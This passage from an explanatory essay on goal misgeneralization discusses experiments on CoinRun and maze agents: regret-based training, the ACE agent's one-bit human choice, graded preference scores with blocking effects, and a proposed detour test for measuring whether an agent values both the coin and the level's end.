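$$G(\pi; \theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi'; \theta) - V(\pi; \theta)$$

A second program searches for levels where the agent has high regret, while the agent learns to reduce that regret. An agent that ignores moved coins would have high regret on exactly the levels that show its mistake, so it would train on more of them. A second theorem shows that a policy whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible also scores within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible on *any* mixture of levels.

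The experiments used grid mazes, not CoinRun. In a maze where the cheese was nearly always in one corner, ordinary training produced agents that went for the corner unless at least about 10 percent of levels had the cheese elsewhere. All the regret-based methods succeeded with 1 percent. In another maze, where a dish usually marked the cheese, ordinary training also succeeded with 1 percent. The 2 percent figure from CoinRun therefore isn't a general rule, and Langosco and colleagues didn't test smaller percentages.

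One of the regret-based methods did worse than ordinary training in a game with keys and chests, because it misjudged how well the agent could have done. When no training level separated the two goals, regret-based training helped only if the second program could create such levels itself. So even the better training method depends on levels in which the cheese has moved. No way of processing the default agent's own levels could have taught it that coins mattered and the end didn't.

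The varied-coin agents are different networks from the default agent, so they are weak evidence of what it intends. A child who grew up in Lyon would have spoken Dutch if she had grown up in Leiden, but that doesn't mean she speaks some Dutch now.

Training the default agent briefly with moved coins would be more informative. If it learned to fetch them much faster than a new network did, it would meet the provisional test of capability that Shah and colleagues use. But this would only show what it can readily learn. It might learn quickly because it already recognises coins and can jump, even if it had never wanted one.

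### One bit from a person

Armstrong and colleagues came close to running this experiment with their ACE agent. It too started with levels where the coin was always at the end. Its input was slightly richer than the default agent's because it included the last two pictures and a bar whose shade showed its last action.

The agent then explored 50 moved-coin levels for 50 steps each, mostly by moving right, with no information about rewards. An algorithm compared the new pictures with situations that had or hadn't brought a reward in training. It produced two hypotheses about what had been rewarded, which turned out to correspond to reaching the end and getting the coin.

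To choose between the two hypotheses, the system can show a person two pictures, one typical of success under each. The person picks the right one, providing one bit of information. The agent then trained for 100,000 steps on moved-coin levels, with the chosen hypothesis in place of a real reward. In a test on 50,000 levels, it got the coin in 71.70 percent, compared with 59.13 percent for the standard agent. A version that maximised the average of the two hypotheses, without the person's choice, got it in 65.42 percent.

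The extra training was only 0.05 percent of the 200 million steps the standard agent trained for. This suggests that an agent already trained on CoinRun can quickly learn to get coins, although 71.70 percent is far from perfect. The algorithm is proprietary and the paper doesn't explain how the algorithm forms its hypotheses, so it is hard to say how much the original training contributed.

For the argument from history, the need for the extra bit matters more than the scores. The system was designed to extract the goal from its training experience, and it ended up with both candidates. The person could choose between them only by knowing what the designers wanted. If getting the coin is the correct reading of the default agent's training, it seems to be correct because the designers wanted it, which would make the coin the designers' goal, and nobody disputed that.

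### Preferences that come in degrees

The version of ACE that averaged its hypotheses had a mixed aim by design, but ordinary training can also produce mixed aims. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples in a game where monsters chased it and it could pick up shields for protection. Its training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were nearly always around. In longer episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters, which made shields useless. It still collected shields at the expense of apples, but less consistently than an agent that always preferred shields would have. Shah and colleagues place its goal in the middle of a spectrum.

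The scores that Brown and Young fitted to their maze agents measure such preferences more systematically. They assume that an agent chooses object $A$ over object $B$ with probability

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \sigma(s_A - s_B), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

No set of scores would fit an agent that preferred $A$ to $B$, $B$ to $C$ and $C$ to $A$. The scores correctly predicted 89.73 percent of held-out pairs, excluding near-ties, so the agents' preferences were mostly consistent, and they came in degrees.

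The agents' preferences also depended on the order of training. An agent that learned to reach a blue diamond and then a red cross still favoured blue things and diamonds afterwards. But when the first object was a *red* diamond, later training on the red cross mostly strengthened the agent's preference for red, and the agent came to value crosses much less than one trained only on the red cross. Red already predicted success, so the agent had little left to learn from the new shape. Psychologists call this "blocking" when they see it in animals.

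Order mattered less than this example may suggest, since reversing the two stages had a strong effect only when the objects shared a feature. Brown and Young built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training alone. It correctly predicted the favoured object in 87.7 percent of clear cases, compared with 87.1 percent for a version that ignored the order and 77.3 percent for one that used only the last stage. So training history helps predict what an agent values. But the prediction also depends on how strongly the network responds to each feature, which can't be determined from the reward.

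In a simplified form of their model, training on one object divides a fixed amount of value between its features in proportion to their strengths. Treating the coin and the end as two features of the same success, with strengths $k_C$ and $k_E$, would give

$$\frac{v_C}{v_C + v_E} = \frac{k_C}{k_C + k_E}$$

Brown and Young's estimates of feature strength imply that a red cross's shape gets about two-thirds of the value and its colour one-third. If the end were nine times as strong a feature as the coin, the coin would get a tenth of the value. If the agent had learned to value the end fully before it noticed coins, the coin would get nothing. That order of learning is plausible, because just going right collects about half the coins in the Procgen version.

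This is only an analogy. Brown and Young placed their objects at random, so location was never one of the features. They used one random seed per agent and tested only mazes. Their networks relied more on shape than colour, whereas the agent that chose the yellow gem did the opposite, so a feature's strength evidently varies between setups. But the model shows how the default agent could value both the coin and the end, and why how much it values each needn't reflect what the researchers rewarded.

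### Measuring a mixed aim with detours

The usual moved-coin test is poor at detecting a weak preference for coins, because touching the coin ends the level. Suppose an agent values reaching the end of the level at 10 and getting the coin at 5, and has learned that touching a coin ends the level. If it meets a coin halfway, taking it would mean never reaching the end, so it should run past. Running past would then show only that the agent values the coin less than the end, not that it places no value on the coin.

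In fact, such an agent should avoid coins in the middle of a level. The default agent doesn't seem to do this either, since Shah and colleagues found that it scored about the same whether or not it could see them. Perhaps it never learned that a coin could stop it before the end of the level, because none did in training. The jumping at the end wall is better evidence, because the agent had nothing to lose there.

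A detour test would offer the agent a choice at a fork, with the coin $a$ steps along one branch and the end $b$ steps along the other, and then vary the distances. Adding distance to the formula that Brown and Young used gives

$$P(\text{coin}) = \sigma\big(s_C - s_E + k(b - a)\big)$$

where $k$ is how much each extra step matters to the agent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $k$ is 0.1 and that the agent chooses each branch equally often when the coin is 20 steps closer. The end's score is then 2 points higher than the coin's, and at equal distances the agent would choose the coin about 12 percent of the time. If it never chose the coin, however close it was, there would be no sign that it valued coins at all.

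Both branches would have to fit in one picture, with the coin above or below the agent rather than behind it, because no coin ever appeared behind the agent in training. The experimenter would also need to repeat the test with an invisible coin, to measure how often the agent takes the coin's branch by accident, and with an unfamiliar object in place of the coin, to check whether the agent is drawn to anything new.

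Nobody appears to have run this test on CoinRun, but Mini and colleagues put their agent in a similar situation, in mazes where it chose between the cheese and the corner. That agent would get intermediate scores for both goals. If the default CoinRun agent also got intermediate scores for the coin and the end, both would be among its aims, and we would still have to find out how much weight it gives to each.
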